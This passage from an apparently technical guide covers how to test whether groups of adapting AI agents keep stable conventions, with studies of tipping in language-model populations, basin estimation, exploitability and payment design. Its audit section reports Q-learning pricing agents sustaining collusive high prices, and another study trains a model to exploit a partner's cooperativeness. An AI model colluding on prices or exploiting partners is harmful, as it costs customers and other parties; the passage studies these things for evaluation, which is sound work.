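If the ordinary agents played best responses to the whole group, they would switch only when more than half of their partners used the new name. The measured *critical mass*, the smallest share of committed agents that overturned the old name, ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name. The 2% was a single agent in a Llama 3 experiment with 48 agents. Flint Ashery and colleagues cite a threshold of about 25% for comparable experiments with people.

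Short memories explain part of the gap between these figures and one half. Suppose that each ordinary agent uses whichever name it met more often in its last five encounters, and let c be the committed share. If a share q of all choices are the new name, an ordinary agent has met it at least three times out of five with probability f(q) = 10q³ − 15q⁴ + 6q⁵. The group can rest only where

q = c + (1 − c)·f(q).

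For small c there is a solution with q close to c, so the old name survives. Above c ≈ 16.5% that solution disappears, and in a large group the new name takes over. A few agents convert after chance runs of encounters, and they then convert others.

Biases towards particular names raise or lower this threshold. A larger minority was needed to overturn the "strong" name, the one a group is more likely to choose from scratch, and Flint Ashery and colleagues describe its basin as larger and deeper. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started on the weak name abandoned it even without any committed agents. A frozen-partner test against such a group would measure how well an agent fits a convention the group is about to abandon.

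### Who meets whom

Real agents seldom meet in random pairs, although random pairing is a convenient assumption. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, October 2026) places the same kind of agent on networks, covering four models and eleven pairs of words. The study uses tables from earlier work that give a model's probability of choosing each word for every possible five-encounter history, so it could simulate populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents without querying the model each time.

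For 10,000 agents, the researchers searched for the committed share needed to overturn an established word in at least half of 200 runs. On their most uneven network, where a few hubs have many links and most agents have few, the median critical share was 2.6% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they sat at random positions and 35% when they occupied the least connected positions. In every condition they tested, the critical share for hubs was no larger than for random positions, and the share for random positions was no larger than for the least connected ones.

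The effect of the network itself was less regular. The figures below are medians over the word pairs, with committed agents at random positions.

| Model | Strong word, everyone meets everyone | Strong word, four neighbours each | Weak word, everyone meets everyone | Weak word, four neighbours each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
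| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Most sparse networks are easier to tip than fully mixed ones, so a test with randomly drawn partners can overstate how robust a convention is. Llama's strong words are an exception, and an evaluator could not have predicted this from the model's behaviour alone. The medians leave out fifteen conditions, all with Llama, in which the established word collapsed with no committed agents. At the other extreme, 27 conditions needed a committed share of at least 95%.

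The network sometimes determined which equilibrium the group reached. With GPT-4o and the words "she" and "he", "she" won at least 95% of the runs when everyone could meet everyone. When each agent had four fixed neighbours, "he" won 71% of the runs with 1,000 agents and all of them with 100,000. For one Llama word pair, the population never agreed on a word when everyone could meet everyone, but it always did when each agent had four fixed neighbours. The agreement disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the neighbours before every encounter, so it depended on agents meeting the same partners again.

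### How far to trust simulated populations

In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) call social simulations with language models "still unreliable". They cite assessments that found the models' behaviour in such settings inconsistent and biased, and they prefer simple agents whose rules are all visible.

This is a serious objection to using language models as stand-ins for people. It has less force when the question is how language-model agents will behave, because their biases are then part of what the evaluator wants to measure. But it does mean that evaluators can't reuse the numbers from these studies. The critical mass varied by a factor of more than thirty across models and names, and the models in both studies are well behind those that companies now deploy. An evaluator can infer almost nothing about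 another model, or about a convention with real stakes, from the 16.6% figure for GPT-4o.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise a different doubt, that the agents may be reproducing textbook results from their training data instead of developing a convention of their own. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, to test whether they recognised the game. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, and somewhat fewer predicted that the group would converge.

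In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that the models they questioned responded as if they were facing a single opponent. Keeping the first successful name works well against one opponent, but in a population it would leave different pairs stuck on different names. They also argue that agents following a memorised script would keep the established name and ignore a minority. The reply is convincing about tipping, but less so when it describes the thresholds as matching experiments with people, since 2% and 67% are both far from the 25% found in those experiments. In any case, the origin of the behaviour matters little to an evaluator, because deployed agents will also be shaped by their training data, and tipping caused by that data still changes which name the group uses.

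Both objections still allow the fairly modest conclusion that groups of language-model agents have several stable conventions, that a minority can move them from one to another, and that this minority can be smallest when its members are well connected. Even a carefully measured critical mass applies only to the period of the test. In most of the settings that Shymanski and colleagues simulated, where agents copy the local majority and the committed minority moves around, the minority always won if the simulation ran for long enough. For three of their four models, Flint Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as safe if it lasted 30 rounds.

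## Testing for stability when the payoffs have no formula

Few deployed agents have a payoff formula. An evaluator with a simulator can refute monotonicity by sampling payoff slopes, but usually cannot prove it. The remaining option is to experiment on the adapting group itself with an *unfrozen test*, in which the partners adapt to the tested agent before the evaluator measures the results.

The five-step procedure below requires a simulator or a controlled trial, copies of the agents, and a way to switch their learning on and off.

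| Step | What a pass means | What a fail means |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Disturb the partners, let them adapt, and time their return | The group recovers from disturbances of this size under this adaptation rule | The tested behaviour is unlikely to last |
| 2. Start from many distant points and count the distinct end states | Any outcome that the runs missed probably has a small basin of attraction | The group has several possible outcomes, and the agent needs a test at each |
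| 3. Train a best response for each agent with the others frozen | The training found no way to gain by leaving | The tested behaviour is not an equilibrium |
| 4. Re-match agents from independent training runs | The result does not depend on having trained together | The result belongs to one particular group |
| 5. Repeat with other adaptation rules and speeds | Stability does not rest on a guess about how partners adapt | The result holds only for some kinds of partner |

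### Step 1: disturb the partners and time their return

The tester lets the group settle and records how every agent behaves, then pushes one or more partners away from that behaviour, for example by forcing a different price for a few rounds. The tester then stops pushing, leaves everyone's learning on, and measures the distance from the old behaviour after each round. If the distance shrinks by a roughly constant factor q per round, the tester reports q.

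When two agents on the shared server play best responses at the same time, q equals b. The table shows what an evaluator who did not know the formula would observe. The last column gives the variance of x1 − x2 when small random errors enter in every round, divided by the variance that the errors alone would produce. This ratio is 1/(1 − b²).

| b | Rounds until 1% of the disturbance remains | Variance of the difference in use |
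|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 1.3 |
| 0.8 | 21 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 44 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 10.3 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 50.3 |

The equilibrium is unique and stable in every row, but recovery takes longer as b approaches 1, where uniqueness fails. This pattern, called *critical slowing down*, makes recovery time a warning sign. If partners took 7 rounds to recover from a push a year ago and now take 44 to recover from the same push, the group is much closer to losing its equilibrium, even though it passes the stability test both times.

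An evaluator who can watch the partners but not push them can get the same information from their ordinary fluctuations. As the equilibrium nears instability, the variance of these fluctuations rises, and so does their correlation from one round to the next, which for x1 − x2 is b. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) recommends both measures as indirect warning signs in groups of adaptive agents when nobody can measure how strongly the agents affect one another.

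A basin can also shrink without slowing the group's recovery. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) shows that if a basin narrows and its sides steepen, variance and correlation fall before the group leaves. Recovery speed can also fail to reveal a shrinking basin in the stag hunt. When 10% of an all-stag population drifts to hare, agents that play best responses return within one round whether hare pays 3 or 3.5. Yet the higher hare payoff raises the share of stag hunters needed to keep the good equilibrium from 75% to 87.5%. The evaluator should therefore increase the push until the group fails to return, and record the size of that push as well as the speed of recovery.

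If the agents act partly at random, the system may return to equilibrium after a push in one run but not after the same push in another. The evaluator can estimate the probability of return as p, the share of n runs in which the system returns. The usual standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is zero when every run returns, which would imply certainty after only a handful of runs. *Deciphering the imprint of topology on nonlinear dynamical network stability* (2016) therefore uses a correction in its simulations. A common version adds two imaginary returns and two imaginary failures, so 50 returns out of 50 count as 52 out of 54, or 96%, with a standard error of 2.6 percentage points.

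### An audit of pricing agents that always came back

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso showed that a disturbance test establishes little when learning is off. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, most of them for two million rounds, and then froze them. In 5,120 trials, they forced one program off its usual price. The pair returned exactly to its old prices in 99.2% of the trials, after about five rounds on average, so an evaluator would record a clear pass.

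However, most of the frozen pairs would have returned after any disturbance. Two frozen programs always move from a given combination of last round's prices to the same next combination. Because there are only 225 combinations, their path must eventually repeat, so every frozen pair ends at a fixed pair of prices or in a cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, only one such end state existed, so the programs would reach it from any starting prices.

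Two controls support this reading. When the researchers forced a program to raise its price, which can only help a rival, the rival still cut its own price in 960 of the pairs, just as it did after an undercut. When they filled the tables with random numbers instead of training them, the programs returned in 70.4% of trials. Training made the return faster and more reliable, but most of the returns would have happened without it.

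They then checked whether either program could gain by deviating. The best response to a frozen partner with 225 states can be computed exactly, and switching to it raised a program's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 programs were already playing a best response, and only one pair had both programs doing so. The single-round undercut that Calvano and colleagues had tried lost money in 92% of the pairs, so an evaluator who tried only that deviation would have concluded that deviating was unprofitable.

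Finally, they re-matched the frozen programs at random. The collusion index, here calculated from prices, fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell almost as far, to 0.138, when both programs came from pairs that had settled on the same price, because their reactions to other prices still did not match.

A return with learning off is a property of two fixed rules and doesn't show that they would be stable under learning. A program that was still learning might find the deviation worth 17.5% and never return, though the audit doesn't prove that it would. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso explain the high prices by saying that the programs stop experimenting before they have tried the profitable deviations. Programs that never experiment again could keep charging those prices for years. Change is more likely to come from a competitor buying better software or an owner retraining a program from scratch.

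The results come from table-based Q-learning in one simulated market. The researchers also trained five more pairs until the programs' policies stopped changing, as Calvano and colleagues had done. In these pairs, the average gain from a best response was 10.4%, smaller but still far from zero. For step 1, the practical advice is to leave both learning and experimentation on, and to run the same disturbance on random policies to see how often a group returns without having learned to.

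### Step 2: start from many distant points

A disturbance test explores only the neighbourhood of one outcome. To look for others, the evaluator needs starting points that have nothing to do with the tested behaviour. Schultz, Menck and colleagues (2016), in *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation*, describe the method for physical systems such as power grids, and it carries over directly:

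1. Choose a probability distribution over starting points and draw n of them independently.
2. Run each until it is clear where it ends up.
3. Count the runs that reach each end state, and divide by n to estimate the size of its basin.

The standard error is again √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of starting points in the basin. The formula does not include the number of dimensions, so 50 runs are as informative for agents with a million parameters as for agents with one, although each run may take much longer.

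The runs can miss small basins. The chance that all n runs miss a basin of size p is (1 − p)^n. For p = 5% and n = 50, this is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%.

| Size of the basin | Chance of missing it in 50 runs | In 100 runs | In 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | less than 0.01% | practically zero |
| 5% | 8% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 61% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 74% |

As a rule of thumb, 3/p runs reduce the chance of missing an outcome that attracts a fraction p of starting points to 5%. If 50 runs all reach the same end state, the evaluator can therefore be 95% confident that all other outcomes together attract less than about 6% of starting points.

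These percentages are relative to the distribution in item 1, and a poor choice of distribution can ruin the test. Suppose 100 agents play the stag hunt, and the evaluator sets each agent's starting choice by a coin toss. The share of stag hunters will then nearly always start between 35% and 65%. It reaches 75% in fewer than one run in a million, so in practice every run ends with everyone hunting hare, and the good equilibrium seems not to exist. If the evaluator instead draws the *share* of stag hunters evenly between 0 and 100%, about a quarter of the runs find it. It also helps to add starting points that the release itself could produce, such as 30% of the population replaced by copies of the new agent, because the release may push the group into a basin that random starts rarely hit.

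The evaluator must also decide when two end states are the same. Comparing the last few points of each run works when agents stop changing their strategies, but *Effortless estimation of basins of attraction* (2021) warns that it fails for cycles and other moving end states. The four server agents that alternate between 0 and 1 would seem to reach two different outcomes if one run stopped a round later than another. Comparing all the strategies visited over a long final stretch avoids this.

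When a run starts near a border between basins, rounding errors can determine which basin it ends up in. Schultz and colleagues found that these errors hardly affect the estimated basin sizes when the border is merely intricate, because they roughly cancel. But in the rarer systems where every neighbourhood of a basin contains pieces of another, their estimates changed by up to 50% with the numerical precision. They suggest repeating the whole calculation at lower precision and checking that the results change by less than the sampling error.

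The same experiment can account for uncertainty about the game. *Basin stability approach for quantifying responses of multistable systems with parameters mismatch* (2016) draws some of the system's parameters at random along with the starting points. If b on the shared server could be anything from 0.8 to 1.2, about half of the draws produce a game with three equilibria, whereas fifty runs with b fixed at 0.8 would all end at the same place.

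### Step 3: train a best response for each agent

In games larger than the one in the audit, the evaluator has to train best responses instead of calculating them. Standard reinforcement learning can do this while every other policy stays frozen. The measure is

gain_i = (best payoff found for agent i) − (agent i's current payoff).

*Exploitability* is the average, over all agents, of what each one gains by switching to its best response while the others stay fixed. If the best responses are exact, it is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. The evaluator should measure this gain for the partners as well as the tested agent, and report each agent's gain separately, because one large gain among twenty agents barely changes the average.

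A trained best response may fall short of the true one, so the measured gain is a lower bound. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) measured the shortfall in small poker and dice games with known exact answers. Opponents that combined neural networks with search won 86% to 97% of what a perfect opponent could win. In a much larger poker game, against a player that always calls, the same method won only 69%, while an older search method designed for poker won 99%. Against a player that acts at random, the trained opponent won 99% and the older method won 65%.

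Different methods seem to miss different weaknesses, so it is worth trying several. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three deviating policies, each with a different method, and reports the largest gain. A gain too large to be sampling noise proves that the group is not at an equilibrium. Finding no gain is evidence of an equilibrium only in proportion to the effort spent looking for one.

A policy's rating against ordinary opponents is a poor substitute for a stability test. Timbers and colleagues trained a poker agent that lost 0.72 per game to a strong program, although a perfect opponent could have won about 2.4. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an opponent trained against one method's highest-rated policy beat it 96% of the time from one side and 91% from the other.

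Language models can fail this test too. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in games where each player gains by being greedy but both lose if both are greedy. The smaller model learned to take advantage of GPT-OSS-120B's cooperativeness. The same training did not produce a model that could take advantage of a frozen agent that had learned to stop cooperating with greedy partners.

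The amount of training the exploit needed is also worth recording, because it gives an evaluator a rough idea of how soon real partners might find the gain. Timbers and colleagues note that a strong chess program with one hidden flaw and a program that always resigns are equally exploitable in theory, but an opponent would find the second program's weakness at once.

A group can pass this step and still be unstable, but step 1 detects the instability. For example, the two server agents pass this step at (0.4, 0.4) with b = 1.5 but are unstable there.

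### Step 4: re-match agents from independent runs

Researchers can train the whole group several times from different random seeds, then form new groups from members of different runs. The usual measure is the average score with training partners minus the average score with partners from other runs, and a gap near zero counts as a pass.

The driving agents in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) pass this test, because agents from five independent runs did about as well with one another as with their own training partners. The pricing programs in the audit fail it badly. Whether failure is bad depends on the true objective. Customers benefit when collusion ends, but a team of warehouse robots that cannot work with a replacement robot is unreliable.

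Testing an agent with partners trained from different seeds is an easy substitute for testing it with partners that other companies have built. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, examined how good a substitute it is. They wrote 22 versions of a training method designed for cooperation with strangers, varying details such as network type and learning-rate schedule. Eleven versions played well enough to keep. In a cooperative game called Yokai, partners from the same version but different seeds scored 4.89 on average, and partners from different versions scored 4.85, a difference well within the margin of error. This suggests that coding details matter little, but all the versions implement one method in one game, so the result is little evidence about partners trained in a different way altogether.

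The number of runs matters more than the number of pairings. In one version, three of the eight seeds produced much weaker policies. If every seed plays every other, those three take part in 18 of the 28 pairings and lower the average. Because the pairings share seeds, the 28 results are far from independent, so Wolski and colleagues let each seed contribute only one pairing when they calculate margins of error. They also found that scores tend to cluster around several separate values, so two or three runs could miss a cluster, just as a few random starts can miss a basin.

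### Step 5: vary the adaptation rule and its speed

The first four steps assume that partners adapt in a particular way, but the evaluator rarely knows how they will adapt. In this step, the evaluator can relax that assumption by varying the learning method, the size and order of updates, the relative speed of different agents, and the delay before agents react.

The speed at which learners update can alone decide which equilibrium they reach. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) studies two learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma who remember only whether both cooperated in the last round. Each has four policies, which makes 16 starting combinations. For a range of payoffs there are two equilibria, one where both always defect and one where both play grim trigger (apart from occasional experiments). When the learners switch to a best response in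 one jump, the basin of the cooperative equilibrium is 1/4 of the starting combinations. When they move their estimates only part of the way at each update, its basin can be anywhere between 1/16 and 3/4, even though the equilibria are the same.

Suppose one agent always defects and the other plays grim trigger. Each would do better to copy the other, so they reach the cooperative equilibrium if the defector switches first and the defecting equilibrium if the other agent does. With one-jump updates, the chance of cooperation is 1/2. With very small updates from random initial estimates, the agent with more to gain from switching tends to switch first. If the defector's gain is half the other agent's, the chance of cooperation is 1/4, and if it is twice as large, the chance is 3/4. Slower learning thus makes the equilibrium that the payoffs already favour more likely, so an evaluator cannot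 assume that it helps cooperation.

Differences in learning speed can also change the result. *Convergence Analysis of Gradient-Based Learning with Non-Uniform Learning Rates* (2019) shows basins of attraction changing shape when one player learns faster. On the shared server with b = 1.5, if both agents adjust continuously from (0.45, 0.42) at the same speed, agent 1 ends up with the whole service. If agent 1 adjusts four times as fast, agent 2 gets it instead, because agent 1 backs off first.

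Delay can make even a unique equilibrium unstable. Four agents that share the server with b = 0.5 and adjust continuously return to 0.4 each if they see one another's current use. If they see it with a delay, they still return when the delay is below about 2.06 time units, but oscillate when it is longer. One unit is the time an agent takes to move 63% of the way to its best response while its partners stay constant. Two agents with the same b return however long the delay is. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) reports a similar critical delay in a model where an institution punishes agents based on old information. In simulations with 240 agents, those that reacted immediately to the delayed signal caused the oscillations, while those that learned from past punishments damped them. A test that uses only sophisticated learners could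 therefore miss an instability that agents following simple rules would cause.

A different learning method can change the outcome. Piche and colleagues trained language models in three social dilemmas. With ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each model maximises its own reward, the models learned to play greedily in all three. With *Advantage Alignment*, they learned to cooperate and to punish greed. This method favours actions that help the partner after the agent has done well, and actions that hurt the partner after the agent has done badly. If a result depends this much on the learning method, the evaluator has to find out which method the real partners use, or state a separate conclusion for each method.

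### Requirements for a valid test with adapting partners

Trivedi and colleagues call an evaluation *dynamic* if the situations in it depend on the tested agent through the responses of partners that update their policies. They set four requirements for a valid one:

- The partners adapt strategically, not at random. The evaluator has to choose what policies they can adopt and how they update, and calibrate both against deployment.
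- The evaluator decides how far the agents model one another. A partner may predict the agent, which may predict the partner's prediction, and any practical test must cut this off somewhere.
- The test names the kind of equilibrium it is aiming at, because the score measures whatever the whole group is approaching.
- Scores are comparable across runs, across tested systems and across groups of partners.

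Trivedi and colleagues conclude that no existing approach meets all four requirements. In many tests for dangerous capabilities, for instance, the counterparties follow a script. Simulated societies let agents interact, but it is unclear whether the simulated members respond as real ones would. Human participants who return for several sessions are more realistic, but only if the intervals between sessions match the pace at which people would adapt in reality. Trivedi and colleagues based this judgement on a survey of the field and did not score each method, but nothing in the studies described here contradicts it.

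The five steps do not meet all the requirements either. Repeated runs and re-matching make scores more comparable, and step 5 requires the evaluator to write down an update rule. Calibration against deployment is the hardest part, because it requires data that simulation cannot supply on how real partners have responded to earlier agents.

### Why a fixed opponent is still useful

Unfrozen tests also have a weakness, because the score has no fixed reference when everyone changes at once. In *Territory Paint Wars*, Singh (2026) trained two agents against each other in a game where they compete to colour the squares of a grid. After 8,000 episodes, one of them won 73.5% of its games against an outside opponent that moved at random, but after 12,000 it won only 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout the decline, because both agents were specialising in beating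 each other and neither pulled ahead.

In a game with one winner, the two agents' win rates add up to about 100%, so a score near 50% shows only that they are evenly matched, whether both are excellent or both are hopeless. A regular test against the random opponent revealed the decline using almost no resources.

Singh also found a remedy, which was to replace the training partner with the random opponent in 20% of episodes. After 12,000 episodes, the win rate against random play averaged 77.1% over ten runs. But the agents had trained against this opponent, so the figure does not show that they would do better against any other. The decline was observed in a single run, in one game and with one learning method.

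A fixed opponent can also mislead in the other direction. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) points out that fixed baselines can reward brittle agents, which exploit an opponent's particular flaws and are easy to exploit themselves, so its evaluation also measures exploitability. An evaluator can keep a few frozen opponents out of training and test the adapting partners against them at regular intervals. The results can show whether the group is improving or its members are only keeping up with each other.

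## What to do when the conditions fail

The checks may reveal a second equilibrium, or show that adapting agents move away from the only one. The evaluator can then narrow the claim, report the worst outcome, have the game changed, restrict who updates or takes part, or recommend a staged release with monitoring. An evaluator can narrow the claim alone, but changing the game requires someone with power over all the agents.

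### Certifying only a region

With b = 1.5, the shared server has two stable equilibria, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an unstable one at (0.4, 0.4). If both agents adapt, no region around (0.4, 0.4) can be certified, however small. A limited claim is possible for the box of joint strategies around (1, 0) in which agent 1 uses at least 2/3 and agent 2 uses at most 2/9. Agent 2's best response to any x1 in the box is zero, and agent 1's best response to any x2 in the box is at least 1 − 1.5·(2/9) = 2/3. Best responses therefore stay in the box and reach (1, 0) within two rounds. Agents that adjust continuously or take gradient steps of size 1 or less also stay in the box.

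The claim should list the shocks it excludes. A jump in agent 2's use from 0 to 0.3 takes the agents outside the box, although they would still return to equilibrium. If both play best responses at once, they fail to return only when the jump exceeds 0.4. A proof often covers only part of the basin of attraction, so it is worth reporting both the proved region and the basin's edge as found by perturbing the agents. Without a proof, running the agents repeatedly from starting points inside the claimed region can show roughly how often they escape.

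The list of shocks should include the release itself. For example, a claim about stag hunters should state how much of the population new hare hunters may replace. The claim also stops applying when payoffs change, because the border of the basin moves with them. A certified region can surround a bad outcome, as the box around (1, 0) does.

### Reporting the worst outcome

Another option is to test the agent at every equilibrium found and publish the lowest result. On the server with b = 1.5, the lowest result is at (0, 1), where agent 1's payoff and the true objective are both 0. Agent 1's average payoff over the three equilibria is 0.19, so publishing only the average would hide the problem.

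The worst outcome may not be an equilibrium. Two server agents that play simultaneous best responses can end up alternating between (0, 0) and (1, 1), which gives each an average of −0.5 a round, less than either gets at any equilibrium. The evaluator should therefore include every end state that the test runs reached, including cycles.

A worst-case report can be too pessimistic if the worst outcome has a tiny basin of attraction, so the estimated basin size should appear beside each score. It is also of little use for patient agents with memory, because by the folk theorem their repeated game usually has equilibria that give an agent barely more than its minmax payoff. An evaluator can calculate that payoff without running any tests, and it doesn't help them choose between two candidate agents. In such games, it makes more sense to report the worst outcome that learning agents actually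 reached.

### Adding a cost

Someone who sets the rules can remove the extra equilibria. Suppose the server's operator charges each agent τ·x_i²/2. Agent i's payoff slope becomes 1 − (1 + τ)·x_i − b·x_j, so the slope falls faster with the agent's own use, while its partner's effect on it stays the same. The matrix test now requires b < 1 + τ. With b = 1.5, the equilibrium is unique once τ exceeds 0.5, and each agent uses 1/(2.5 + τ).

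| τ | Each agent's use | μ | Rounds of best responses until 1% of a disturbance remains | Smaller use if the payoff formula is off by 0.02, in opposite directions for the two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.323 | 0.1 | 72 | 0.123 |
| 1 | 0.286 | 0.5 | 17 | 0.246 |
| 2 | 0.222 | 1.5 | 7 | 0.209 |

At τ = 1, the guarantee reduces each agent's use from 0.4 to 0.286. Without the charge, adapting agents would not stay at 0.4. One of them would end up with nothing, so it is fairer to compare 0.286 with 0. The last column shows that the smallest sufficient charge is a poor choice, because a small error in the payoffs then does more damage than a higher charge would.

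The agents need not lose money. If the operator pays each agent's charge to the other, incentives stay the same, because the amount an agent receives doesn't depend on its own use. Each then earns 0.122, up from 0.08 at the old equilibrium, because both had been overusing a congested service.

An operator who already knows that 0.4 is the right level could instead penalize each agent by τ·(x_i − 0.4)²/2. This penalty is zero at 0.4, leaves the equilibrium there and makes it unique for the same values of τ. When the right change is less obvious, the nearest certified game that Leon and colleagues compute may suggest which payoffs to change, but someone still has to impose the new payoffs on the agents.

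### Making agents choose partly at random

Entropy regularisation is a similar device for agents that choose from a list of actions. It adds T times the entropy of an agent's choice probabilities, −Σ p·ln p, to that agent's payoff, where T is a number called the *temperature*. Entropy is largest when the agent picks every action equally often. The agent's best response is then to choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(payoff/T), so it chooses better actions more often but still sometimes chooses worse ones. If every agent responds to the others in this way, their joint strategy is a *quantal response equilibrium*. These equilibria approach Nash equilibria as T approaches zero, and at a very high T the agents choose every action almost equally often.

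In any finite game, a high enough temperature leaves only one such equilibrium, and a continuous-time model of Q-learning converges to it (a known result restated in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, 2024). In *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024) give a sufficient level for agents on a network who add up their payoffs from each neighbour. An agent's level is its number of neighbours multiplied by the most that one neighbour's change of action can alter the payoff of any of the agent's actions. If every agent's temperature exceeds its level, the equilibrium is unique and the learners converge to it. The level is 4 for two stag hunters, 8 for hunters in a ring, whether the ring has 20 members or 20,000, and 76 for 20 hunters who all play one another.

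These levels are safe but far from tight. For two hunters, the probability p of hunting stag must satisfy

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(4p − 3)/T)).

This equation has three solutions at low temperatures but only one when T is above about 0.28. In the equilibrium that remains, both hunt hare. Randomness removes the equilibrium that is easier to upset, which here is the better one, where both hunt stag. At T = 4, where the general guarantee begins, the hunters choose stag 42% of the time and get an average payoff of 2.45, less than the 3 they would get by always hunting hare.

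Hussain and colleagues also measure how far such an equilibrium is from a Nash equilibrium. At a quantal response equilibrium, the payoffs of two actions differ by T times the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. The most an agent could gain by switching to its best action is therefore

T·(ln p_max − Σ p·ln p),

where p_max is its largest choice probability. For the hunters at T = 4, this is 0.55.

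The guarantee requires much less randomness between pure opponents. Hussain and colleagues prove that any temperature above zero is enough if one side's gain is the other's loss on every link of the network. The games that need a lot of randomness are those in which several conventions compete, which are also the games where an evaluator most wants a unique equilibrium.

An owner might raise the temperature temporarily to move a group out of a bad convention. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, prove that for any factor M, such a period of exploration can leave the agents at least M times better off in some games and M times worse off in others, even if only one agent explores. Stag hunters who spend long enough above a temperature of 0.28 switch to hare and keep hunting it after the temperature returns to zero.

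### Selecting a convention among language models

In *DICE*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (June 2026) applied entropy regularisation to teams of language models. They argue that such teams are often unstable because several conventions could work, such as dividing up a task or debating it, and nothing in the system selects one.

In their simplest example, two players each choose L or R. Both earn 1 if both choose L, 0.7 if both choose R, and nothing otherwise. The number of equilibria falls from three to one at a temperature of about 0.261. The one that remains favors the better convention, with players choosing L about 97.5% of the time and earning 0.95 on average. At 0.425, the temperature at which their simple proof guarantees uniqueness, the average payoff is only about 0.75. Unlike the stag hunters, a pair stuck on R could gain from a temporary increase in randomness.

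Their general theorem allows a different temperature for each agent and situation. It assumes finitely many states, actions and observations, bounded rewards, and agents that remember what they have seen. The equilibrium is unique if the lowest temperature exceeds a *coupling constant*, which measures how far the agents' effects on one another push the game away from being monotone. The difference between the two, the *margin*, takes the place of μ. Xie and colleagues describe a coupling constant of zero as full cooperation, which is misleading because the L-or-R game is fully cooperative, yet without randomness it has three separate equilibria, which no monotone game can have.

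They estimated the margin directly only in a text version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players cannot see their own cards. The players were two frozen copies of Qwen3-4B, a small language model, each with a trainable layer that chose its high-level actions.

| Temperature, relative to the default | Estimated margin | Game score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.032 | 16.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.058 | 17.8 |
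| 1 | 0.074 | 18.7 |
| 2 | 0.091 | 18.0 |
| 4 | 0.118 | 15.4 |

With no entropy term, the margin was negative and the score was 14.3, so some randomness helped. Above the default setting, however, the margin kept growing while play got worse.

The reported margins are hard to take literally. The default temperatures were 0.01 and 0.1, and a margin of 0.074 at the lower one implies a coupling constant of −0.064. A game with that constant would be monotone even without randomness, but the margin reported for that case is negative. The estimates seem more useful for comparing settings than as certificates.

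For larger tasks, calculating the coupling constant took too much computation, so Xie and colleagues instead tracked how much the models changed during training. On six reasoning and planning benchmarks, they report average gains over comparable methods of 4.3 percentage points with frozen models and 8.5 with fine-tuned ones. Part of the frozen-model gain came from running each problem eight times and selecting an answer. With a single run, the frozen-model version scored 79.8%, against 78.5% for three agents with fixed settings. These scores measure accuracy, not whether a team returns to its convention after a disturbance. A single designer also set every agent's temperature, which is seldom possible when partners belong to other companies.

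### Payments designed for stability

Economists have tried to design payment rules that are stable from the start. A common setting is a public good, such as a shared facility, where only each participant knows how much they value it. In a *Lindahl allocation*, each participant pays a personal price equal to what one more unit is worth to them. Healy and Mathevet (2012), in *Designing stable mechanisms for economic environments*, looked for rules that have this allocation as a Nash equilibrium and also make best responses a contraction. They proved that no such rule exists if each participant submits a single number, but that some exist if participants submit more than one.

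These rules sometimes need fine tuning. In *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (2017), the rule for a public good with N agents contains a parameter that must lie between √((N − 1)/N) and 1. The lower limit is about 0.87 for four agents and 0.995 for a hundred. *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability* (2026) automates the tuning for a resource-sharing problem. It restricts payments to quadratic functions, like the server charge, and finds their coefficients from matrix conditions. The resulting payments balance, nobody loses by taking part, and agents that see only noisy results and group totals still converge to the equilibrium.

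Laboratory tests suggest that such design choices affect real behaviour. In *Out-of-equilibrium performance of three Lindahl mechanisms*, Van Essen, Lazzati and Walker (2012) found that a rule by Chen brought people closest to equilibrium and did so fastest. But the features that produced this result also led to sizeable taxes and subsidies while people were adjusting. Chen's rule is *supermodular*, meaning that each person's best response rises when others raise their choices, so the experiment does not directly test contraction. Healy and Mathevet argue that supermodularity is the wrong property to aim for. In an earlier public goods experiment, Chen and Plott (1996) found that a higher setting of one parameter led people to play best responses more often and made convergence faster and steadier. Both experiments used human participants, and software that updates thousands of times a day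 may behave differently.

### Slower updates and different participants

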